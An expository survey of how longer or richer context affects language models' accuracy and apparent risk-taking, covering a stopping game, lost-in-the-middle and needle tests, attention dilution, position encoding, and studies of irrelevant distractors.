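# Does More Context Make Language Models More Cautious or More Reckless?

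## What counts as context, caution and recklessness

A language model extends a text by repeatedly producing the next small piece and adding it to the end. It relies only on its parameters, which training has fixed, and its context, which consists of the instructions, any documents or news, the conversation so far, and whatever the model itself has already written. Chatbots, coding assistants and game-playing agents all work this way. A fuller context often leads to better decisions, as their operators usually assume, but it can also change how much a model stakes, how often it declines to answer, and whether it tries an unfamiliar option. Such a change may reflect a shift in willingness to take risks or a loss of competence. The two are easy to confuse, so we need definitions to tell them apart.

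### Tokens, windows and growing histories

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words break into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. Images and audio also become tokens, with a small image counting as 258 and a second of audio as 32. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the far larger body of text used in training. Everything in a request counts toward the window, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), tool descriptions, files, the model's answer, and any reasoning it writes before answering.

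Context windows have grown quickly. Simon Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* quotes Steven Johnson recalling that a window held about 1,500 words when work began on Google's NotebookLM in the summer of 2022. By late 2026 the leading models have windows of around a million tokens, or some 700,000 words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google's Gemini 4 models have 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output combined. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million, as does DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* for V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro. The largest recent figure is four million tokens, announced on December 2, 2026, in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*.

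A model's default context window can be smaller than its maximum. On October 12, 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced an increase in GPT-6.1 Sol's default from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens in two of the company's products. Users can still set it anywhere up to a million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Sottiaux called the new default the best balance of experience and performance for most users, so OpenAI does not treat the largest window as the best one for them.

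An agent is a language model that acts in steps and receives the result of each. Its actions and their results fill its context window even if no one pastes in a document. A coding agent asked to repair a program starts with the system prompt and the request. When it writes a command to open a file, the software running the agent appends the file's contents. It then writes a change and runs a test, and the software appends the test's output too. The model takes this whole history as input at each new step. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates such a session in a 200,000-token window, where the system prompt takes up only 4,200 tokens. If each later action and its result added 2,000 tokens (an invented but modest figure), the history would pass 100,000 tokens by the fiftieth step.

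When the context window fills, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. Developers can also clear old tool results, which works well for files the agent can fetch again. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in context by default, while older ones drop it. Two agents at the same step of the same task may therefore have quite different text in context.

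### Five ways to make a context richer

"More context" covers at least five kinds of addition. For example, a model that orders stock for a shop might have to decide how many umbrellas to buy for next week.

- Padding is text that an experimenter adds only to make the input longer. A chapter on the history of glass would do.
- A distractor does not help with the task either, but it may pull the model towards a wrong answer. An order sheet from another shop, with its own umbrella figures, is a good candidate.
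- Relevant facts bear on the decision. A forecast of heavy rain is one, and it should change the order.
- A record of past rounds gives earlier decisions with their results: how many umbrellas the shop bought each week and how many it sold.
- The model's own earlier outputs include its plans, reasoning and guesses. If it wrote on Monday that the supplier delivers within a day, that sentence is still there on Thursday, true or not.

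These kinds of context can be hard to separate. Whether a passage is padding or a distractor depends on the task and perhaps on the model, and the history of any game contains both the model's own moves and their results. The distinction between results and outputs still matters, because a result such as a sales figure is evidence about the world, while a model's earlier guess adds no evidence, however often the model repeats it.

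People often fail to distinguish these when they talk about long contexts. "Context rot" now means that a model becomes less reliable as its input grows, even though the task stays the same. The phrase comes from a June 2025 comment by Workaccount2 on the forum Hacker News, which Willison reproduces. Workaccount2 thought that quality falls fastest when a context fills up with "distractions and dead ends", and added that with Gemini 2.5 even good context begins to rot at around 100,000 tokens. The first claim concerns distractors and the model's own failed attempts, while the second concerns length alone. An experiment can separate the two effects only if it varies one while holding the other constant.

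### A stopping game

Judging whether a player takes too little risk (caution) or too much (recklessness) requires a standard, which a small game can provide. The player holds a pot B and at each step can either stop and keep it or continue. If the player continues, the pot grows by g with probability 1−p, and with probability p the player loses everything and the game ends.

Continuing once more and then stopping yields (1−p)(B+g) on average, against a certain B for stopping now. The extra step pays when

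(1−p)(B+g) > B, that is, when B < g(1−p)/p.

With p = 0.1 and g = 10, the limit is 90. Below 90, taking another step gains money on average. At exactly 90, stopping and continuing are worth the same on average (0.9 × 100 = 90), and above 90 every further step loses money on average.

Looking one step ahead is enough here because the pot only grows, so once the player has passed the limit, no later step is worth taking either. Mathematicians call such problems monotone. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains why the one-step rule is optimal for them, though games with no fixed end must meet some extra conditions. The game is a version of the burglar's problem, which *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* states formally: a burglar adds up the takings of successive burglaries, and a single arrest reduces the total to zero. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional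 Optimal Stopping Problems* (2017) lists the burglar's problem among the classical problems that this method solves.

Suppose four players each start from an empty pot many times. The first always aims to stop at 40, the second at 90 and the third at 160. The fourth picks 20, 90 or 160 at random each time, with equal probability.

| Player | Stops at | Chance of losing the pot | Average winnings |
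|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 34% | 26.2 |
| Optimal | 90 | 61% | 34.9 |
| Reckless | 160 | 81% | 29.6 |
| Noisy | 20, 90 or 160 | 54% | 26.9 |

Three of the players win less than they could, but we can't tell why from their winnings alone. The cautious player, which has a steady policy, finishes within a point of the noisy player, which has none. Going bust often doesn't prove recklessness either, since the optimal player goes bust in most games. The noisy player goes bust *less* often than the optimal one, although its targets average exactly 90. The pots that players collect are also a biased measure. The noisy player usually survives when its target is 20 and seldom when it is 160, so its successful stops average about 58, and an experimenter who looked only at those would report that it was cautious.

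Asking for the decision repeatedly at the same pot separates noise from caution and recklessness. At a pot of 60, the cautious player always stops, the reckless player never does, and the noisy player's answers vary even though the situation hasn't changed. Noise can also look like a shift toward caution or recklessness, depending on how the player started. A player who always stops at 10 has little room to stop earlier, so random mistakes will make it look bolder. The same kind of mistakes will make a player who habitually overshoots look more cautious.

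A steady policy can also rest on a false belief. A player who thinks the risk of loss is 20% when it is 10% computes a limit of 40 and stops there. One who thinks it is 6% computes a limit of about 157 and, because the pot grows by tens, stops at 160. The first plays exactly like the cautious player and the second exactly like the reckless one, though neither has an unusual taste for risk. Stopping early isn't always an error, either. A player who values money by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, does best to stop at 50.

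This is why a known optimum matters so much once text is added. Suppose a model stops at 90 with the bare rules and at 40 after reading a document. If the risk of loss has risen to 20% according to the document, 40 is the right answer and the model has used the document correctly. If the document contains nothing about the game, the change needs another explanation.

A study also needs a length-matched control. Giving a model the record of 50 past games makes its context more informative but also longer, perhaps by several thousand tokens. The study should therefore compare this condition with both the bare game and the game plus padding of equal length in the same position. If stops move from 90 to 60 with either addition, length explains the change, whereas a change only with the record is due to its content. Matching is complicated because, with some Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6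 and Sonnet 5, Anthropic's software inserts a running count of the remaining tokens after each tool call, so a longer history also changes what the model is told about how much room it has left.

### Misreading risk, preferring it, and wavering

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to measure belief, preference and noise separately. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through unseen wind, assigning urgency to a patient, and dividing money between safer and riskier assets. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers graded from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). The researchers then fitted a curve relating each participant's decisions to the danger they perceived. The curve's average height measures the participant's risk attitude,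 and its slope measures how strongly their decisions respond to danger. Because the curve uses the danger each participant reported, a model that takes a risk only because it misjudges the danger is not counted as bold.

The team measured noise separately by repeating identical situations 30 times and checking how far the danger ratings spread and how often similar ratings led to the same decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied very little on either measure. Qwen3-Max's ratings of the same drone flight varied widely (a spread of 52% of the mean), but similar ratings led to the same grade of decision every time, so the noise was in its belief rather than its choice. Grok 4 showed the opposite weakness in the patient task, where similar ratings led to its most common decision only 66% of the time.

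Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues treat it as a single exception to a general trait, which is a fair description, but one exception among six models is a lot. When Grok 4 is included, the correlation between the drone ranking and either of the others drops to 0.33, which chance could easily produce. The drone ratings are also weak because players gave them after the flight, when they already knew how it had gone. The experiment is useful here for its method, but it doesn't show how attitudes change as a context grows, because the team reset each model's memory between trials.

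### What studies count

Few studies of added context use a task as transparent as the stopping game. The others count whatever their setting lets them count, and these counts don't necessarily rise and fall together.

Betting experiments, such as those with simulated slot machines, record the size of each bet and whether the player goes bankrupt. A player who makes larger bets is not always more likely to go bankrupt. In a game with losing odds, a player who keeps making small bets will eventually lose everything, while one who makes a single large bet and leaves may well come out ahead.

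Studies of question answering usually measure caution by abstention, which means declining to answer because there isn't enough information. Refusal looks similar but means declining a request because the model judges it harmful. A model that has read many documents might abstain less because it has more information to answer from, yet refuse as often as before. Either rate can also change because the model has become less competent. For example, a model that has lost track of its instructions may comply with a dangerous request without having become more tolerant of danger.

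Exploration, or choosing a less-known option to learn about it, looks risky in the short run. Over a hundred rounds it is often the prudent choice, because a player who settles on the first decent option runs the larger risk of missing a better one. Cooperation is just as ambiguous, since it exposes a player to exploitation, but refusing to cooperate may start a long and damaging cycle of retaliation. A model that cooperates and explores less as its history grows could count as more cautious on both measures and still get the worse results expected from recklessness.

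### Information overload in people

The word "overload", which often appears in discussions of long prompts, comes from research on people. That research is not evidence about language models, which do not get stressed or read under time pressure.

Okada, Okuhara and Kiuchi (2025), in *Factors Predicting Information Overload During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Digital Age*, define information overload as receiving more information in a given time than a person can process. Overloaded people decide more slowly and less accurately. They ignore too much information and have trouble relating details to the whole. The usual explanation draws on cognitive load theory, which began in educational psychology and starts from the limits of working memory. Both a difficult subject and poor presentation add to the load, and poor presentation uses up attention needed for the subject.

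Experimenters impose such load with a second task. Samson and Kostyszyn (2015), in *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior*, had 90 students in Warsaw play ten rounds of a trust game. In each round, a student could send up to 10 units to a partner, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. Students with no second task sent 6.92 units on average. Those who had to remember a string of seven characters sent 4.87, and those who listened to a disturbing noise sent 5.23. The partner was a computer program that returned about half of its money in every round but one, so each unit sent usually brought back about 1.5, and students who sent less usually earned less. Samson and Kostyszyn also cite earlier work in which load made people less willing to take risks.

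The students under load sent less overall, which seems cautious, but they were also quicker to change course after a single good or bad round. Their partner's last move predicted their choices better than their own previous behaviour did, while the reverse was true without load.

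## How input length and position affect accuracy

Language models do worse at many tasks as their input grows. The evidence comes mostly from tests with known answers, where the score is the number of correct replies, so it measures competence rather than willingness to take risks.

### Lost in the middle

An early and much-cited result concerns where in the input a fact stands. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. They gave each model a question along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were distractors: a search system picked the passages that looked most relevant but lacked the answer. The researchers then moved the right passage up and down the list. For comparison, they also asked the questions with no passages and with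 the right passage alone. Twenty passages came to about 3,000 tokens, and at that length the models got these percentages right:

| Model | Right passage 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
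| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed the paper's well-known U-shaped curve. It fell by 22 points as the passage containing the answer moved from first to tenth position, and recovered less than half of that by the last position. With the passage in tenth position, the model did worse than with no passages at all. The prompt restricted it to the search results, so when it missed the passage, it may not have used an answer it had learned in training. The scoring checked only whether a correct answer appeared in the output, so it counted both confident mistakes and abstentions such as "the documents don't contain the answer" as failures.

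Position affected Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B much less, with accuracy differing by less than five points between the best and worst positions. Adding other passages to the prompt lowered their accuracy far more. MPT-30B scored 81.9% when given only the passage containing the answer, but at most 56.3% when the prompt included 19 others.

The effect of length also depends on where the right passage is. Liu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window on all three list lengths. When the list grew from 10 passages to 30, the model's accuracy fell by 3.5 points if the right passage came first and by about 10 if it was in the middle, but rose by a point if it came last. Every added passage was also a plausible distractor, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages made the task easier for every model,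 but the models still did worst when the right passage was in the middle.

In a second task, the models received up to 300 pairs of random, meaningless identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while the 16,000-token GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst. It reached 100% when the researchers put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a request that comes only at the end cannot affect how they represent the list. But the same change made almost no difference to the question-answering task, which suggests that finding a matching string and using a relevant passage are different problems.

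In ordinary use, a longer list of search results is also more likely to include the answer. But when Liu and colleagues let the search system choose all the passages, increasing the number from 20 to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about one point for Claude-1.3.

### Needles and shared words

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023, gave developers a quick way to check models' growing context windows. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long run of unrelated text and asks the model a question about it. The tester varies the text's length and the needle's position, then plots accuracy for each combination. Models soon scored close to 100%.

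Those scores overstated the models' ability, because the question usually repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this overlap in *NOLIMA*. One of their needles mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share no important words, so the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. Of the 13 models tested, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Questions that repeated the needle's wording remained far easier at the same length.

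The researchers also separated length from position by adding text before the needle while keeping it within the last 2,000 tokens, equally close to the question. Accuracy on questions that needed two steps of inference still fell as the total length grew. A model can therefore miss a fact even when it is far from the middle of the input.

Small models still do badly on this test. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On an ordinary question-answering task, the same model drops only from 85.2% to 75.4% over that range. The two tests therefore give very different estimates of the length at which a model becomes unreliable.

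### Attention dilution

Part of the explanation lies in attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The model computes a vector from the current token (the query) and compares it with a vector from each token in the context (the keys). Each comparison yields a score s, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

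The model then uses these weights to average the information in the tokens. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 and N irrelevant tokens all score 0. The relevant token's weight is e^8/(e^8 + N), where e^8 is about 2,981. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens the weight is 0.75, and with 100,000 it is 0.03. Each irrelevant token still scores 0, but there are a hundred times as many of them, and together they receive 97% of the weight.

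A model can compensate by giving relevant tokens higher scores. To hold the weight at 0.75, the score must equal ln(3N), where N is the number of irrelevant tokens. That is 8.0 for 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 12.6 for 100,000 and 14.9 for a million. The required score grows slowly, so better training could plausibly raise scores enough for longer windows, and dilution need not set a fixed limit on window length.

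The formula also applies to the needle tests. If removing shared words lowers the relevant token's score from 8 to 5, its weight among 1,000 others falls from 0.75 to 0.13. A single distracting token with a score of 7 takes as much weight as 1,097 neutral ones, so a short passage that resembles the evidence can draw more weight away from it than pages of filler. These numbers are invented and describe one attention operation. A real model runs many such operations in each of dozens of layers, and some may concentrate their weight heavily on exact matches.

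### Why position matters

Softmax by itself does not depend on token order, so a token with a score of 8 gets the same weight at the start, in the middle or at the end. The U-shaped curve must have another cause, and researchers have proposed several that could operate together.

The direction of processing favours the start of the input because each token draws only on earlier ones. The first passage can therefore influence how the model represents everything after it, while the last can influence little except the question. Liu and colleagues compared these models with Flan-UL2, which has a separate encoder that processes the input in both directions. On inputs within its 2,048-token training length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions. On longer inputs, accuracy again fell when the answer was in the middle, so the length of the training texts appears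 to matter too.

Position encoding tends to favour the end. A model needs some way to represent order, and many use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on where their tokens stand. Each pair of coordinates then adds a term to the score of the form

|q| |k| cos(φ + dθ)

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two vectors in that pair, φ is the angle between them before rotation, d is the distance between the tokens, and θ is a rate that differs from pair to pair. At short distances the terms can reinforce one another. At long distances the angles spread out and the terms partly cancel, which lowers the score of a distant token whatever its content.

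If this were the main cause, changing the encoding should help a great deal. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts the rotation according to the question, which raises Qwen2.5-7B's score on the test without shared words from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. These gains are large, but the adjusted model still loses about half its accuracy between those lengths. MPT-30B's accuracy also dips slightly for information in the middle of the input, although the model uses a different encoding that penalises distance, so the rotary method can't be the only cause.

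Training data may also explain why models miss information in the middle of long inputs. In most long documents the next word depends mainly on nearby text, so a model gets little practice at retrieving one detail from the middle of 30,000 tokens. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tests this idea with artificial examples of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions depend on a single segment of about 128 tokens, and others require the model to combine two or more segments. After training on these examples, a version of Mistral-7B lost much less information from the middle. Training can therefore reduce the bias, though this result doesn't prove that poor training data caused it.

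Liu and colleagues also looked at whether instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, could make a model favour the start of its input, since the request often comes first in the tuning examples. MPT-30B had a U-shaped accuracy curve both before and after tuning, and the gap between its best and worst positions shrank from nearly 10 points to about 4. Size made a clearer difference in the Llama-2 family, where the smallest model favoured only the end of the input and the two larger ones favoured both ends.

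### Length without distraction

In all these experiments, a model might fail because it doesn't find the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, asked whether length lowers accuracy even when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the beginning, and inserted padding between the two. This arrangement should be easy because the evidence is in one piece and in a favourable position.

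The researchers used four kinds of problem. In one, the model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. The others came from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). To check retrieval, they asked the model in a separate run to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted a single wrong character as failure.

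The first experiments padded the input with essays by Paul Graham. With about 7,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding variables fell 59 points from 96%, while its recitation score fell only 8 points. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell 44 points from 68%, and its recitation score fell 2 points. At 30,000 tokens, Llama could still copy 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

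Recitation is a strict but indirect check, because a model may find the evidence when told to copy it and still fail to use it when solving the problem. The check does rule out the simplest explanation, that the model can no longer access the evidence.

Essays might also distract the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Scores were generally higher than with essays, but 30,000 spaces still lowered each open model's score by at least 7 points on every task, and Llama's by 48 points at adding variables. In one example, a model had to find x3 given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. It answered 146 without padding, but with 25,000 spaces inserted, it correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer. A study that counted abstentions would have recorded this error as caution.

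The researchers then masked the padding, which means that they blocked the model from attending to it at all. The evidence and question kept their distant positions, with nothing visible between them. The percentages of correct answers still fell:

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
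| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens drop out of the softmax sum and the evidence competes with the same tokens as in the short prompt. Only the distance d has changed. Both models use rotary encoding, in which a greater distance changes the attention scores even if the words stay the same. Du and colleagues link the losses to training that favours some positions over others. Some of the loss may also occur because a gap of 30,000 masked tokens is unlike any normal text. Llama lost 50 points on programming with masking but only 19.4 with visible spaces.

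Adding tokens can lower accuracy even when the distance between the evidence and the question stays the same. When the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, so that it stood right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. "Length alone" thus covers at least two things, more tokens to attend to and a longer distance between the evidence and the question, and either can lower accuracy without the other.

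Du and colleagues report overall losses of 13.9% to 85%, but that range doesn't describe the larger commercial models they tried. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and about 3 or less on every other task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The recitation check is missing for these models because they sometimes refused to copy long inputs. Claude's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably failed to give a usable answer in many cases. The drop could reflect refusals or faulty formatting as easily as bad reasoning.

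In the proposed remedy, reciting before solving, the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then receives a new, shorter prompt that contains only this evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, the method raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding, so a few points of the gain are unrelated to length. GPT-4o improved by up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a common long-context benchmark.

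The method depends on the model copying the right material. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because those models often retrieved the wrong evidence and would have done worse with the method than without it. Automatic compression also depends on keeping the right material. LLMLingua-2, which shortens a prompt by deleting tokens it rates as unimportant, cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one RULER task from 86.4% to 56.2% at 4,000 tokens.

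### Choosing from a fixed list

Many practical decisions are choices among a few given options, such as which tool to use or which of two replies is better. General decision models specialise in these choices, assigning a probability to each option in a single pass without writing out their reasoning. A model that must pick an option also can't lower its score by hedging or going off topic.

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested whether such choices remain accurate in long contexts. They compared Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI, with two general language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three became less accurate as inputs grew. On LongBench, a collection of questions about long documents, Jev scored 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on those of around 20,000. The longer items are different questions, so they may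 be harder for reasons other than length. But accuracy also fell with length in the team's other two tests, which avoid that problem by placing the same kinds of question in 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens of text.

In BABILong, one of these tests, a model reads a long text with simple statements about people moving between rooms scattered through it, and must say where someone is. Duan and colleagues grouped the answers by where the supporting sentence appeared. Every model did worst when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. The U-shaped accuracy curve seen in 2023 still appeared in October 2026, but it was shallower than GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

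Results from the same month seem to contradict this. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), Jev found the right record under all 105 combinations of text length (up to 20,000 tokens), number of options (up to 64) and position of the record in the text. It was less accurate when an answer depended on several records. The researchers gave it a log of changes to a user's projects and asked for the current list. Accuracy dropped with only two changes, and with 16 it ranged from 53% to 80%, even though Jev answered correctly when asked about each change separately. Of 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier version of the same user's list.

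The two studies may be compatible. In BABILong a person can move more than once, so the model has to find the latest of several similar statements, which is more like tracking changes than looking up a record. In a sequence of decisions, an outdated answer is also more misleading than a random one, because a player that acts on the size of the pot five rounds ago holds a steady false belief that can be mistaken for an attitude to risk.

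Larger models' accuracy can be much steadier as inputs get longer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports results at several input lengths on *LongRewardBench*, in which a judge chooses the better of two responses to a long text. The small decision model Kev-4B scored 78.0% at 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at 8,000. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% up to 64,000 tokens, although the longest group had only nine items. Written reasoning contributed little to that stability, since GPT-5.6 scored only 1.4 points higher with it than without it, averaged over all lengths.

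### Current frontier models

The strongest models now lose almost no accuracy on retrieval tasks with inputs of up to about a million tokens. They still lose accuracy when they must combine many facts, but this happens at far longer input lengths than it did for earlier models.

The usual test of retrieval is the eight-needle version of MRCR, which fills a long conversation with similar requests and replies. Eight of the requests are identical, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. This is harder than finding a single odd sentence because the other seven replies closely resemble the correct one. Early in 2026, models with equally large windows differed widely on this test. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, reports a score of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens and points out that the advertised window reveals little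 about reliability.

GraphWalks tests something closer to reasoning. It fills the context with a list of links between points, which the model must trace. In the breadth-first version, the model follows links outwards from a starting point for a given number of steps. The score, F1, falls when the model misses points or includes wrong ones. Agentpedia quotes the results for two Claude models from Anthropic's system card, and OpenAI published the MRCR results for its own models in September 2026.

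| Model | Test | Score on shorter input | Score on longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Eight-needle MRCR | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Eight-needle MRCR | 100 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |

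GPT-6 Astra's MRCR score falls by less than 4 points between the two ranges, while its predecessor's falls by almost 18. Willison took the result as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing challenge. That seems right for retrieval, but MRCR tests whether a model can reproduce text. Du and colleagues' experiments showed that smaller models could recite evidence perfectly and still fail to use it, so Astra's score doesn't show whether it reasons as well over 900,000 tokens as over 9,000.

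The Claude results suggest that some difference remains. Mythos 5's score on the breadth-first task drops by about 12 points between 256,000 and a million tokens. It scores 97.5 at a million tokens on another GraphWalks task, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one. The model can evidently still find individual links in an input that long, but it makes more errors when each step depends on the one before.

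## How irrelevant text misleads a model

Du and colleagues found that even blank padding can make a model less accurate. Ordinary text can also suggest a wrong answer, because a sentence that has no bearing on a problem may still contain a number, a name or a rule that the model might use.

### One extra sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, demonstrated this with school mathematics. They chose 100 problems that models of the time could solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. A problem of this kind might read:

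> Priya bakes 7 trays of rolls, with 12 rolls on each tray. By noon she has sold 60 of them. *Priya's brother bakes 15 loaves every weekend.* How many rolls does Priya have left?

The answer is 24 with or without the italicized sentence. A model that also subtracts the loaves gets 9. This distractor should be hard to ignore because it stays on the topic of baking, mentions a relative of Priya's, and contains a number of about the right size. Shi and colleagues varied all three features. An easier distractor might be that Tom lives at number 4,000.

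Their main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which they prompted in several ways. Chain-of-thought prompts show the model an example solved step by step, least-to-most prompts show it how to split a problem into smaller questions, and program prompts have it write a short Python program. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | No distractor | Distractor | Distractor, told to ignore irrelevant information | Distractor, example also has one | Distractor, majority vote of 20 answers |
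|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 88.1 |
| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 93.4 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |

Voting among 20 answers helped most. With the first two prompts, at least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them and its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. The model was still far from reliable. When a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every version containing irrelevant text, the chain-of-thought prompt scored 6% without voting and 30% with it.

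The scores without a distractor are inflated because the researchers picked problems that at least one of their methods had already solved, so any rewording might have lowered them a little. Comparing one kind of distractor with another avoids this problem. With the chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 80.7% when the extra sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. The choice of names and numbers in the sentence mattered less, changing accuracy by about 8 and 4 points respectively.

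Worked examples also add context, and adding more of them didn't always help. Using four examples instead of one raised chain-of-thought accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But the same change lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% on problems that contained irrelevant text and needed more than two steps, when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, now handle these problems well. Researchers have therefore built harder tests. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from graphs of linked quantities, which let them control exactly where each distractor attached. The distractors led models to choose wrong steps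 and make more arithmetic errors. Training on strong distractors improved accuracy, even on problems unlike the training examples.

### Chroma's comparisons

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) made the phrase "context rot" widely known. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages for a model to read, so it benefits if developers conclude that models need short, focused inputs. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

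Chroma's basic experiment kept a question and its needle fixed and added more unrelated text around them to isolate the effect of input length. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models could match even the dissimilar pairs in short inputs, so the pairs themselves weren't too difficult. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position.

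A second experiment isolated the effect of distractors by adding them at each input length. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The distractors were a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a tip from a high-school classmate, and a tip the author no longer believed in. A single distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the harm was greater in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. With only four for each topic, the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

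Chroma also compared coherent essays and papers with versions that had the same sentences in random order, so only the flow of ideas differed. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text, although a stray sentence might be expected to stand out more in an orderly essay. Chroma offers no firm explanation.

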